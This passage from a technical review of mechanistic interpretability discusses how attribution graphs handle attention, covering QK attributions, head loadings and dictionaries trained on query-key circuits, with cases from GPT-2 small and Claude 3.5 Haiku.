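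The World War II question is more worrying because researchers could not fill in the missing step with a known mechanism. The graph traces the answer to the label "B" but omits the step that connects the label to the correct year. Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They proposed that such features guide attention, but they could not rule out other mechanisms. For example, the model might mark "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use that mark to attend directly to "B". Kamath and colleagues later looked for such mechanisms by decomposing the attention scores.

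The acronym case is harder to judge. The prompt already contains the "N" of "National", so the model does not need to produce it, and the graph shows the word having very little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues hypothesise that "National" contributes mainly by changing attention patterns, which might, for example, help heads identify the words that still need an initial. The graph cannot be used to test this, because a word that only changes attention patterns looks the same in it as a word that does nothing.

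The acronym case therefore calls for more caution than "Aunt Sally". When a graph consists only of edges that copy the answer from somewhere, something is obviously missing. The acronym graph gives a plausible explanation without "National", and nothing in it shows whether that explanation is complete. A missing edge means only that one feature did not affect another through the paths the graph includes.

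Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is the key part of the computation on a wide variety of prompts, and they call finding a good way to handle it one of the most important directions for future work. They add that analysing heads one at a time could mislead if one behaviour is spread over several heads.

### Frozen attention in later work

The approach has spread partly through circuit-tracer, an open-source library by Hanna and colleagues (2025) that computes attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes it as the reference implementation, and the website Neuronpedia displays such graphs for selected models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses the library for Qwen-3 models, explains in an appendix that the software detaches attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the gradient calculation. Direct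 effects between nodes are then exact, but they exclude the effects of features on attention patterns.

Researchers who use the library for standard attribution graphs inherit this choice. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses the library to study how models represent different languages. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it to trace the origin of the signals detected by linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. Both treat the attention calculation as a constant, as do Golimblevskaia and colleagues when they calculate contributions on a particular input.

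Tools that simplify a finished attribution graph cannot restore effects through attention patterns that the graph omits. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, for example, groups related features automatically to save manual work, but it takes the graph as its input, so its simplified version omits the same effects.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes both images and text, and freezes its attention patterns. Freezing them could hide an important part of the explanation when the answer depends on which region of the image the model attends to. Value paths can show that a text token received information from a certain region, but not why the model attended to that region rather than another.

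*DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to FLUX.1 [schnell], which generates images from text. Like earlier work on language models, it stores the attention weights and treats them as constants, and it gives tractability as the reason. It leaves explaining why the model attends where it does to future work, as a separate, harder problem. The standard graph therefore still omits the second step of the 2021 plan, even for an image model.

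Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced *Circuit Tracing*, has shifted over the past year from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

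## Splitting attention scores into feature pairs with existing dictionaries

The second step of the 2021 plan, explaining why a head attends where it does, may not need a new kind of dictionary, because any dictionary that reconstructs the residual stream also splits every attention score into feature pairs. Researchers can therefore take SAEs or transcoders already trained for other purposes, trace value paths as usual, and then compute QK attributions for the heads that turn out to matter. However, these dictionaries were trained to reconstruct activations with few features, not to explain scores with few pairs, so a score may split into many small terms.

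### A head in an Othello model

An early example comes from *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which studies a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers trained dictionaries on the embeddings and on the output of every attention and MLP layer.

One head in the second attention layer attends to the opponent's moves. From token 14, a black move, it attends strongly to token 13, a white one. In the feature pairs that contribute most to this score, the query-side features mark the current move as black and the key-side features mark the earlier move as white. Position embeddings also contribute on both sides, presumably because the players alternate, so a move's place in the sequence usually indicates its colour.

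These top pairs do not explain why this score is higher than the score for one of the player's own moves. They are also a small fraction of the total, because about 1,000 features are active at each position even in this small model, which gives roughly a million pairs per score.

### Alternating between value paths and scores in GPT-2 small

Language models have many more scores to choose from, and most of them have little to do with any particular output. Ge and colleagues narrow the search by working backwards:

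1. Start from an output or a feature and trace its value paths with the attention patterns fixed.
2. Pick the heads that carried most of the effect and split their scores into feature pairs.
3. Trace the value paths again, this time from the features in the largest pairs, to find out where those features came from.

The second and third steps can repeat, because the new value paths pass through heads whose scores also need explaining.

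Their induction example uses the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The tokeniser splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", a feature that promotes single capital letters is active and helps the model predict "M". Through value paths, one feature at the first "M" supplies 35.0% of the capital-letter feature's activation, and the next seven supply another 33.0%. Most of this contribution passes through one head in the sixth layer.

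That head's score comes mainly from "Web" features at the second "Web" matching "preceded by Web" features at the first "M". The "preceded by Web" features get their content through a third-layer head that attends to the previous token. The standard attribution graph for "Aunt Sally" leaves out this kind of match.

Ge and colleagues also studied indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". When the prompt begins "When John and Mary" instead, the same heads take part, but the features are completely different. Earlier research had treated the two versions as the same problem.

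If "John" comes first, "Mary" follows "and", and a feature marks "Mary" as the second of two joined names. The second "John" activates an induction feature for "and", the word that followed "John" the first time. This helps activate a feature at the final "to" for retrieving the name after "and". A head then matches that feature with the one on "Mary" and copies the name.

If Mary comes first, this route would lead to "John". The model instead marks "Mary" as a central entity in the text, and a different feature at "to" makes the head attend to that mark. Studying the heads alone would not reveal this difference. Ge and colleagues call their account of the John-first circuit "non-rigorous" and caution that their analysis is specific to certain inputs.

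Another team studied the same task with SAEs trained on attention outputs, and tested the role of "and" directly. They took attention outputs from prompts with different names and added filler, which matched the original prompt only in whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". They inserted these outputs into the original run at the second mention of the repeated name, in two layers that contain induction heads. The model kept about 93% of its preference for the correct name, on a scale where removing the outputs counts as zero. When they instead used prompts that differed from the original only in replacing "and" with "alongside", it kept about 43%.

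They then examined part of the attention score in a head that copies names, using query-side features that an earlier head had moved to the end of the prompt. Eight feature pairs explained 62% of the variance in this part of the score over 100 prompts, and terms involving a dictionary error explained about 15%.

The key-side features in these pairs mark a name that follows "and". The pairs raised that name's score when the prompt repeated the name before "and", which made the name after it the right answer, but lowered the score when the prompt repeated the name after "and", which made it the wrong answer. A linear edge from the "name after and" feature would need a positive weight on the first kind of prompt and a negative weight on the second.

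The same team built a tool that recursively traces value paths from an attention-output feature to the residual-stream features at an attended token, then to the earlier attention-output features that produced them. In "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", the tool traces a feature for female pronouns back to the token "anda", where features for female first names are active. The tool keeps the attention patterns fixed and stops at MLP layers because these SAEs do not provide a linear route through an MLP.

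Dictionary quality limited both projects. Ge and colleagues' SAEs explained 69% to 92% of the variance in attention outputs, depending on the layer. The other team could not trace the whole circuit from features alone, because substituting their SAEs in the first layer and several later ones disrupted the model's behaviour on the task.

### Which heads carry an edge

The researchers in these studies worked on small models and could pick out the important heads by inspection. Kamath and colleagues wanted to explain attention in the attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a single edge can combine many heads, so they first had to find which heads carried each edge before asking why those heads attended where they did.

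With transcoder features, this is hard because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Suppose the features are $L$ layers apart in a model with $H$ heads per layer. At each layer, the earlier feature's content can pass through one of the $H$ heads or skip the attention layer along the residual stream. This gives $(H+1)^L - 1$ routes that use at least one head. With 12 heads per layer, as in GPT-2 small, there are 12 routes for one layer, 2,196 for three and about 4.8 million for six. The number is even higher if we count routes through the same heads but different intermediate token positions separately.

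A standard attribution graph avoids this problem because one backward pass sums all the routes without listing them. The problem arises when researchers want to divide the total among the routes. Transcoders whose features write to several layers do not help, because content can still pass through several heads on the way to the next feature.

The solution is to insert features often enough that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to do this:

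- replacing the attention layers with multitoken transcoders
- training SAEs on the output of each attention layer and adding their features to the transcoder graph
- training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting features only in adjacent layers

They chose the third because, in the other two, reconstruction errors built up in the residual stream across layers until error terms dominated the attributions.

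With residual-stream SAEs, an edge between adjacent layers has three parts, which go through the attention layer, the MLP layer and the residual connection. The attention part may involve several heads in parallel but never in sequence. The MLP part is a gradient through the original neurons, so it changes with the input, whereas a path through transcoder features would have fixed weights. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that such attributions may be hard to interpret or may hold only for one prompt. In effect, they give up the linear edges that transcoders provide within a position to see which heads connect different positions.

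The contribution of each head to an edge is its head loading. For a feature $c$ at position $j$ and a feature $b$ at position $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$z_c(j)\; z_b(i)\; \bigl(d_b^\top W_{OV}^{h}\, d_c\bigr)\; A_{ij}^{h} .$$

This resembles the edge through a head in a transcoder graph, except that it uses the later feature's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector and multiplies by that feature's activation. Kamath and colleagues leave out the encoder because an SAE's encoder only finds the activations, whereas a transcoder's encoder is part of the replacement model.

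The two activations are the same for every head on an edge, so the ranking of heads depends only on the product of the OV weight and the attention weight. Suppose one head has an OV weight of 0.8 and an attention weight of 0.95, and another has 0.3 and 0.5. The products are 0.76 and 0.15, so the first head contributes 84% of the attention part of the edge. A third head that attends as strongly as the first but has an OV weight of zero contributes nothing, so its attention does not need to be explained for this edge.

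Head loadings help only if a manageable number of heads carries each edge, which is not guaranteed. In a case study in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than forty heads of an ordinary model were needed to account for 80% of an edge's attribution. Kamath and colleagues describe the groups of heads in several of their examples as small or limited, but in at least one experiment they had to change many heads at once.

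### Repeated names in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features run through a small set of heads. The QK attributions for these heads suggest two heuristics: attend to any name, and attend specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. The match is therefore less literal than in the simplified example, where "current token is Aunt" matched "previous token was Aunt".

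To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only where those heads computed their scores, leaving the values they copied unchanged. With the features removed, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is much stronger evidence than the list of pairs alone, because the intervention changes only the part of the computation that the pairs are meant to explain.

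The experiment required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the heads they were not changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, as one would expect if the other heads normally act as backups. They left a closer study to future work.

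Head loadings are harder to interpret because heads can compensate for one another. A loading measures how much a head carried on the prompt, not how much the output would change without it. Removing a head with a high loading may have little effect if the other heads can adapt. Freezing the other heads' attention patterns makes the effect clearer, but the model then behaves in a way it would not in normal use.

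A related prompt contains more than one match. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" on the query side matches "token after Mary" on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features on both sides match each other. The contributions form a table like this, with ticks for the large ones:

| | "token after Mary" | "name of aunt/uncle" |
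|---|---|---|
| **"Mary"** | ✓ | |
| **"name of aunt/uncle"** | | ✓ |

If a single query direction matched a single key direction, every row of the table would be a multiple of every other row. But this table has two independent rows, so its rank is at least two. Kamath and colleagues add that this picture is greatly simplified, because several other kinds of pairs also contribute. A label such as "induction head" can therefore cover several matches that happen to increase attention to the same token.

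### Opposites and multiple-choice answers

The model completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand", meaning "big". The earlier attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but it did not explain why the model reversed the meaning here and not in every sentence containing "petit". According to the head loadings, these edges run through a limited set of heads. The attention scores of these heads depend on features for "opposite" on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side.

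When the researchers inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the prediction of "grand" became much weaker. The model began to predict "petit" and French words with similar meanings, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the adjective features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The reversal therefore depends partly on whether these heads attend to the adjective.

For the question about when World War II ended, the missing step was how the model connected the label "B" with the correct year. The attention scores of the heads that carry the answer depend on "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and more strongly when query-side features indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

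Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and then also adding them to the tokens of A or C. The model's answer changed, which supports their account of how it chooses among the options.

QK attributions could not fully explain how the model works out that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question itself, but error terms hide the inputs that come from other tokens. QK attributions extended the explanation by one step, but the quality of the dictionary limited how much further it could go.

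### Heads that check whether a statement is true

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model answers "Yes". If "red" replaces "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by working out that bananas are yellow and comparing this with the colour in the question.

Tracing backwards from the answers shows that "Yes" depends on a feature for plausible properties of things and "No" on a feature for discordant statements. Both features get strong input from the token "banana", mostly from fairly generic noun features. The inputs differ somewhat between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain the opposite answers.

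The heads that carry the inputs do explain them. One group, the concordance heads, carries the edge in the yellow prompt, and another, the discordance heads, carries it in the red prompt. Both attend from the colour to "banana", but the same pairs of features have opposite effects on their scores:

| | "yellow" with "banana" | "red" with "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| **Concordance heads** | raises the score | lowers the score |
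| **Discordance heads** | lowers the score | raises the score |

A graph that freezes attention and sums over all the heads would show a path from "banana" to one feature in the first prompt and to a different feature in the second. It would not show why the paths differ, because the colour affects the answer by determining which heads attend to "banana".

In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" even when these changes were moderate. Scaling the output of a single head from either group also flipped the answer, and scaling several heads strengthened the effect. Turning a "No" into a "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger changes than turning a "Yes" into a "No" through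 the discordance heads. They suggest that a "Yes" may require several checks to succeed, while one failed check may be enough for a "No".

The same heads respond to arithmetic. The concordance heads attend from "23" to "5" in "18+5=23?" more strongly than from "23" to "6" in "18+6=23?", and the discordance heads do the reverse. The query-side features in these pairs represent numbers in steps of five. The researchers again found no clear sign that the model first computes the sum.

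Some of the evidence does not depend on any prompt. The pair coefficients are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to have the same signs as these coefficients, which researchers can check without a dictionary. It is still unclear which other properties these heads can compare, or exactly what they copy from the attended token.

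### What a list of pairs leaves out

These examples show that QK attributions can lead to explanations that hold up when tested with an intervention. But each list explains only one score, so researchers have to look by hand for inhibition and for competition between positions.

Kamath and colleagues also leave out the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" example. If a text mentioned several people with titles, the heads that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt should attend to the nearest title. Feature pairs such as "first name" with "title before a name" don't explain why the nearest title would score highest. With rotary position embeddings, some positional information enters the score without being in the residual stream, so residual-stream features can't represent it.

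*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for studying heads across many texts instead of one prompt at a time. The tool computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens on request and displays them alongside examples of where the head attends. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of poetry to the line break after "dream". The feature pair with the largest attribution matches a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break. The head does ordinary induction except that it matches sounds instead of tokens, and this difference is visible only in its QK attributions.

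In another case, the features explained why a different head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an apparently unrelated "a". The largest feature pair joined a feature for Ivory Coast with one for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. Together with other tests, this suggested that the head tends to attend to places that don't belong together rather than ones that do.

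Accurate attributions can also suggest the wrong general rule. The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit remainder, and one head attends from the remainder back to the "1". On individual examples, the largest feature pair matches "current token is 1" with a feature for that remainder. This suggests a rule that covers every year up to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried all the years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested this cutoff.

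They also returned to the head that selects multiple-choice answers, and found no multiple-choice questions among the texts where it was most active. The head seems to do something more general, matching content the model has marked as relevant with a position where the model is about to use it. But the features differ between contexts. A sentiment-classification task, for example, has its own pair, and its key-side feature is never active together with the multiple-choice query feature. A researcher studying one prompt would therefore describe only one instance of the head's behaviour.

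Studying the head's weights partly solves this problem, because they do not depend on a prompt. Luger and colleagues projected the "correct answer" feature through the key weights and looked for other features whose projections were close to it. The features they found also marked relevant content, even though they were nearly perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has one general function, but they do not yet have a description precise enough to test on every example. They also note that they studied only individual pairs of tokens, so they would have missed any behaviour that depends on competition between keys.

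### Dividing credit among queries, keys and values

QK attributions explain an attention score, and head loadings identify the edges that the score affects. Because the two are separate, they don't give a single number for the effect of "current token is Aunt" on "say Sally". One way to get such a number is to pass credit backwards through the scores as well as the values. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) does this with a method called UNPACK. The method takes a single forward pass, and it needs no dictionary because its units are whole components such as heads, MLP layers and token embeddings.

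UNPACK starts with each component's direct contribution to the predicted token. When it reaches a head, it first divides the head's credit among the positions that the head attended to. It then splits the credit at each position into three equal parts:

1. The key part goes to components at the attended position, in proportion to what each adds to the score when the query is fixed.
2. The query part goes to components at the attending position, in proportion to what each adds to the score when the key is fixed.
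3. The value part goes to components at the attended position, in proportion to what each adds to the copied content in the relevant direction.

The process repeats until the credit reaches the token embeddings. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum would produce very large shares, so the method sets a minimum size for the divisor, which can cause some credit to be lost.

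In the simplified "Aunt Sally" example, the same rule divides the head's contribution of 1.53 among the features as follows. The last column shows how much that contribution would drop if the feature were removed, assuming the other positions' scores stay the same.

| Feature | Part | Credit | Drop if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sally" | value | 0.51 | 1.53 |
| "previous token was Aunt" | key | 0.45 | 1.09 |
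| "current token is Aunt" | query | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| "first name" | key | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| "expects a name" | query | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The credits add up to 1.53, and the two Aunt features, which get nothing when attention is frozen, now get a substantial share. But the equal split is a convention, and none of the credits matches the effect of removing the feature. The split also ignores softmax, so the "English text" feature would get most of the key part even though it raises every score equally. Chen and colleagues do use the variation between positions, which would be zero for this feature, in a separate measure of how strongly two components interact.

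On 100 indirect object identification prompts for GPT-2 small, the best version of UNPACK with all three parts (query, key and value) gave the most credit to the correct name in 97% of cases. The corresponding version with only the key part did so in 21%. This comparison adds the query and value parts together, and there is no version with only the value part, so it doesn't show how much the attention scores add to what researchers could already find by tracing values with attention frozen.

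A second test is more informative about attention. Intervention experiments had already shown that certain heads stop the model from repeating the wrong name by changing the queries of the heads that copy names. Chen and colleagues started from the copying heads and followed only the query part. The expected heads appeared every time, and their median rank was first among all earlier heads outside the first layer. Value paths alone cannot recover this connection because it works only by changing where the copying heads attend.

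However, the researchers knew in advance to look at the query part. When they ranked components by total credit, MLP layers and early heads accumulated large scores simply because so many paths ran through them. The growing number of paths is also a problem again. UNPACK can total the credit for each token without listing the paths, but to name individual paths it has to discard small contributions and keep only the 2,000 largest. A connection made up of many weak paths could therefore be missing from the list, particularly in deeper models. Chen and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, but only on this one task, where researchers already knew much of the circuit.

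## Training dictionaries on the query-key circuit itself

Dictionaries that reconstruct the residual stream also have to represent content that a given attention layer never uses. Researchers have tried two ways of training dictionaries to explain attention patterns instead. Both learn separate features for queries and keys and score them by how well they reproduce the pattern. The first starts with every possible feature pair and removes the ones that don't matter. The second allows each query feature to interact with only one key feature from the start.

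### Learning features from the attention pattern

Two researchers tried the first approach on GPT-2 small in 2024. For each layer they studied, they trained one dictionary to predict queries and another to predict keys, both from the normalised residual stream. Each dictionary predicts for all twelve heads in the layer at once.

Each feature has one encoder vector, which reads the residual stream, and one decoder vector with twelve slices of 64 numbers, one slice per head. A single feature can therefore influence several heads to different degrees.

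The training does not directly compare the predicted queries and keys with the real ones. Instead, the researchers compute attention patterns from the predictions and compare those with the model's own patterns. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $D(s)$ is the divergence between the model's pattern and the softmax of the scores $s$, the loss is

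$$D(\hat q \cdot \hat k) \;+\; D(q \cdot \hat k) \;+\; D(\hat q \cdot k) \;+\; \sum |z|^{1/2},$$

leaving out the relative weights of the terms. The hats mark predictions from the dictionaries, and the sum covers the activations $z$ of both dictionaries.

The first term is the main one, but on its own it would allow the dictionaries to rotate all of a head's predicted queries and keys together, because this doesn't change their dot products. The second and third terms prevent this by requiring each prediction to work with the model's real keys or queries. The researchers later told a reader that training also converged without these two terms, but took longer and ended with slightly worse reconstructions.

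The last term favours a few strong activations over many weak ones. One activation of 4 gives a penalty of 2, while four activations of 1 give a total penalty of 4.

When the training loss compares attention patterns instead of scores, the dictionaries don't have to reproduce score variation that softmax removes. If they reconstruct the weakest competitor's score in the "Aunt Sally" example as −5.5 instead of 0.5, the squared error in that score is 36, but the KL divergence between the patterns is only 0.09.

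### Pruning the table of feature pairs

The dictionaries identify query features and key features, but not which query features interact with which key features. For head $h$, the pair coefficient $w^h_{ac}$ is the dot product of the head's slices of the two features' decoder vectors. The researchers calculated this coefficient for every pair and every head.

Simply keeping the largest coefficients would not work, for two reasons. First, a large coefficient has little effect if both features are usually weak. With activations of 0.1 each, a coefficient of 1.0 adds only 0.01 to the score, while a coefficient of 0.1 adds 10 if both activations are 10. Second, a large coefficient can come from interference between features that never occur in the same text, or that occur only in the wrong order, since a head cannot attend to later tokens. Training could place the vectors of such features close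 together to save space, because the resulting large coefficient would do no harm.

So they trained a mask with one number, $\mu^h_{ac}$, for every entry in the table. With bias terms left out, the score becomes

$$\hat s^{\,h}_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} z_a(i)\; \mu^h_{ac}\, w^h_{ac}\; z_c(j).$$

Every mask value starts at 1. Training again minimises the KL divergence from the model's pattern, this time with a penalty on the mask values. Pairs that do not help reproduce the pattern end up with a mask value of zero.

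Masking solves a problem with sorting pairs by size. A mask could remove a pair that raises every score equally, like the "English text" pair in the "Aunt Sally" example, without making the reconstruction worse.

The mask also gives a single table for all prompts, whereas the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues must be computed separately for each pair of positions. But the mask's selection depends on the training text, so training might remove a feature pair that matters only in a rare kind of document.

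The remaining pairs are also only one possible explanation of a pattern. A head can favour "Sally" because one pair raises the score for "Sally" or because other pairs lower all the competing scores by the same amount. The penalty selects the explanation with fewer pairs, which may not match how the model produces the pattern.

### Results in GPT-2 small

The dictionaries trained for layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from zero, have 2,400 features each, with between 14 and 20 active per token. A score therefore has about 200 to 400 feature-pair terms before masking, compared with 10,000 if 100 features are active on each side.

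The reconstructed patterns looked accurate, apart from small discrepancies where attention was more spread out. Substituting them into the running model recovered almost all the performance lost when the model's patterns are set to zero. This test is weaker than it sounds, because setting the patterns to zero does less damage than removing other parts of the model.

To avoid choosing only favourable examples, the researchers also looked at indirect object identification, where earlier work had identified the important heads. They examined two heads in layer 10, one that copies names and one that suppresses copying. The same feature pair was the most active for both. Its key feature is active on names, and its query feature is active where the text involves several people and a name would make sense as the next word.

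The two heads thus seem to attend to names for the same reason but do opposite things with them. Only their OV circuits can explain that difference, so even a perfect account of the attention patterns would explain only part of what these heads do.

A second query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, also interacts strongly with the name feature. The copying head attends to names more strongly for some of these query features than for others. The researchers suggest this could explain why GPT-2 small has so many apparently redundant heads for copying names: each may specialise in certain contexts and do something else in others.

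Some randomly chosen pairs also made sense. One query feature is active on months, and the key feature paired with it is active on numbers, which could help the model guess the day in a date. Another pair connects prompts to subscribe or follow with earlier text that indicates what to subscribe to. But many features and pairs remained opaque. The researchers interpreted them by reading the texts that activated them most, which they warn is error-prone, especially for pairs. They did not test individual pairs by intervening on them, although Kamath and colleagues later used interventions to test the "name of aunt/uncle" features.

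The pruned table was most useful for a query feature that was active on a large share of tokens. The researchers could find no pattern in the texts that activated it, but one of its strongest connections was to a key feature active only on the beginning-of-text token, and this connection affected several heads. The query feature therefore seems to send attention to the first token, which mostly switches those heads off. Such a feature would plausibly be active often, because a head may have nothing useful to add on most tokens.

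This suggests that biases alone do not produce default attention to the first token. The evidence is indirect, though, because a dictionary trained to reproduce attention patterns might use a feature where the model uses a bias.

### How much the mask removed

The full table for a layer has about 69 million entries (2,400 × 2,400 × 12 heads). After masking, between 25,000 and 51,000 remained, a reduction of more than 99.9%. Most of this reduction came from dead features rather than from the mask. Roughly 80% to 95% of the features in each dictionary were essentially never active, so all their entries could be removed without loss.

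| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries between live features, all heads | Share of the full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 | 2.2% |

Deleting the dead features alone would remove 98% to 99% of the table. The researchers report that the mask removed 80% to 90% of the entries between live features. The counts in the table imply somewhat more, since keeping even 51,000 of the 482,000 entries in layer 6 would mean removing 89%. If all the entries that survive the mask belong to live features, each live query feature still interacts with about 8 to 30 key features per head.

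The researchers offer two explanations for the dead features. QK circuits may use far fewer features than the residual stream can hold, or the training may have been poor, since it did not include standard methods for reviving dead features. However, the number of live features changed little when the researchers varied the dictionary size and learning rate, which usually affect it considerably. This is some evidence for the first explanation, but a persistent training problem could produce the same result.

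The live features were also active much more often than those of ordinary SAEs for the same layers, partly because so few features were live. If 14 to 20 query features are active per token and only 144 to 270 are live, the average live query feature must be active on about 5% to 14% of tokens. In a dictionary of 24,576 features with 100 active at a time, the average is 0.4%.

It makes sense for a feature that sends attention to the first token to be active often, but frequent activity is a problem for more specific matches, such as the induction match between "Web" and "preceded by Web". A dictionary with 157 live query features cannot have a separate feature for each of GPT-2's 50,000 tokens. It could represent tokens as combinations of features, but then each feature pair would explain little on its own.

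### Ordinary SAEs, position and scale

In reply to a reader's question, the researchers said they had briefly tried training ordinary SAEs to reconstruct queries and keys. These SAEs needed about 16,000 features each to produce patterns of similar quality, compared with 2,400 per dictionary in the researchers' method, so a table of feature pairs would have 44 times as many entries. The researchers took this as further evidence that much of the variation in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention, although they had spent little time on the SAEs and probably had not trained them well.

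Another reader worried that the features might mix position with meaning. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so a dictionary could learn a feature for "name near the start of the text" instead of separate features for names and positions. The reader proposed measuring the percentage of each feature's variation that position explains. If the dictionary separates position from meaning, this should be close to 0% or 100% for every feature. The published results do not include this measurement. It would be particularly useful because some heads attend mainly by position, and readers could not tell this from the pair coefficients alone.

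Scale is a more basic limitation. Without a mask, the decoder vectors determine every pair coefficient, so there is no need to store the whole table. The mask has a separate trained value for each pair, so it must be stored in full. Even in these small experiments, the mask has about nine times as many values as the two dictionaries have weights. For dictionaries of 30 million features each, the size of the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mask would need 900 trillion values per head.

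The researchers acknowledge that having to start from the full table could limit the method. Removing dead features before training the mask would have helped in GPT-2 small, leaving at most 1.5 million entries per layer. It would help less with a dictionary whose features are mostly live.

### One key feature for each query feature

Anthropic's interpretability team tried to avoid the table altogether. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues described a method they call QK diagonalization. It gives each query feature exactly one key feature as a partner, so that the score is

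$$s_{ij} = \sum_f p_f(i)\, r_f(j),$$

where $p_f(i)$ is the activation of query feature $f$ at position $i$ and $r_f(j)$ is the activation of its partner at position $j$. All other combinations have a coefficient of zero by design. In the language of the table, only the entries on the diagonal remain.

With 24,576 features on each side, a head then has 24,576 possible matches instead of 604 million. If 100 features are active on each side, a score has at most 100 terms instead of 10,000. Each term also has a simple interpretation, because the query feature represents what the head searches for and the key feature what it finds.

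The diagonal form can represent some many-to-many attention patterns with a single pair. Suppose a head attends from any of three titles to any of four names. An ordinary table would need twelve pairs to express this, but if all twelve have the same coefficient, one diagonal pair between "title" and "name" is enough. By contrast, a head that attends from each of 1,000 words to an earlier copy of the same word needs about 1,000 diagonal pairs, because each word must match only itself.

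The singular value decomposition already diagonalizes every score, using at most 64 terms for a head with 64 dimensions. But its directions are generally active on every token and may not have a meaning people can state. A sparse version is therefore useful only if far fewer than 64 terms are active at a time, which is why Jermyn and colleagues wanted an L0 well below the head's number of dimensions.

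They trained the features as follows:

1. Pass a head's query and key vectors through separate encoders to get the activations of the query features and key features.
2. Multiply each query feature's activation by its partner's, add up the products, and apply softmax.
3. Minimise the squared difference between this pattern and the model's own, with penalties on the query activations, the key activations and their products.

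A further penalty on features whose input is below the activation threshold keeps them from going permanently inactive. In later experiments, the researchers trained on all heads in a layer together. A feature could then read from several heads' queries and keys, and a learned weight determined how much it contributed to each head's pattern.

### About 1,000 induction features

The team had trouble finding any setup that reproduced attention patterns accurately with an L0 (the number of active features) well below the number of dimensions in the head. Their target was a normalised squared error of about 0.25 or less, which would still leave roughly a quarter of the variation in the pattern unexplained.

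In almost every version tested, only about 1,000 induction features contributed much, and adding more made almost no difference. With an SAE, by contrast, a larger dictionary normally gives a better reconstruction at the same L0.

When Jermyn and colleagues trained on a single head, the extra features were usually dead or active too rarely to have any real effect. When they trained on several heads and allowed positive and negative weights, the extra features stayed active but cancelled out, with half raising scores and half lowering them, and had no net effect on the error. They found this puzzling because the extra activity incurred a penalty without improving the pattern.

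The induction features were usually interpretable, and many matched something more complex than a repeated token. Some matched surnames, syllables in words starting with C or K, or words for directions.

Induction may suit this method unusually well. A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes the ideal QK circuit of an induction head as matching "current token is X" with "previous token was X". Each query feature has one natural partner, so the table is already roughly diagonal. An induction head may also match "previous token was Y" with "the token two back was Y", which again gives each feature one partner.

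Other behaviours need not have this form. For example, the concordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond to "yellow" together with "banana", and might respond to many other combinations of objects and properties. If objects share some properties and not others, pairs such as "yellow" with "yellow things" cover only part of what the head responds to, and the number of diagonal pairs grows with the number of properties. So induction features could dominate more because of what the method can express than because of what attention heads do.

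### Architecture or training?

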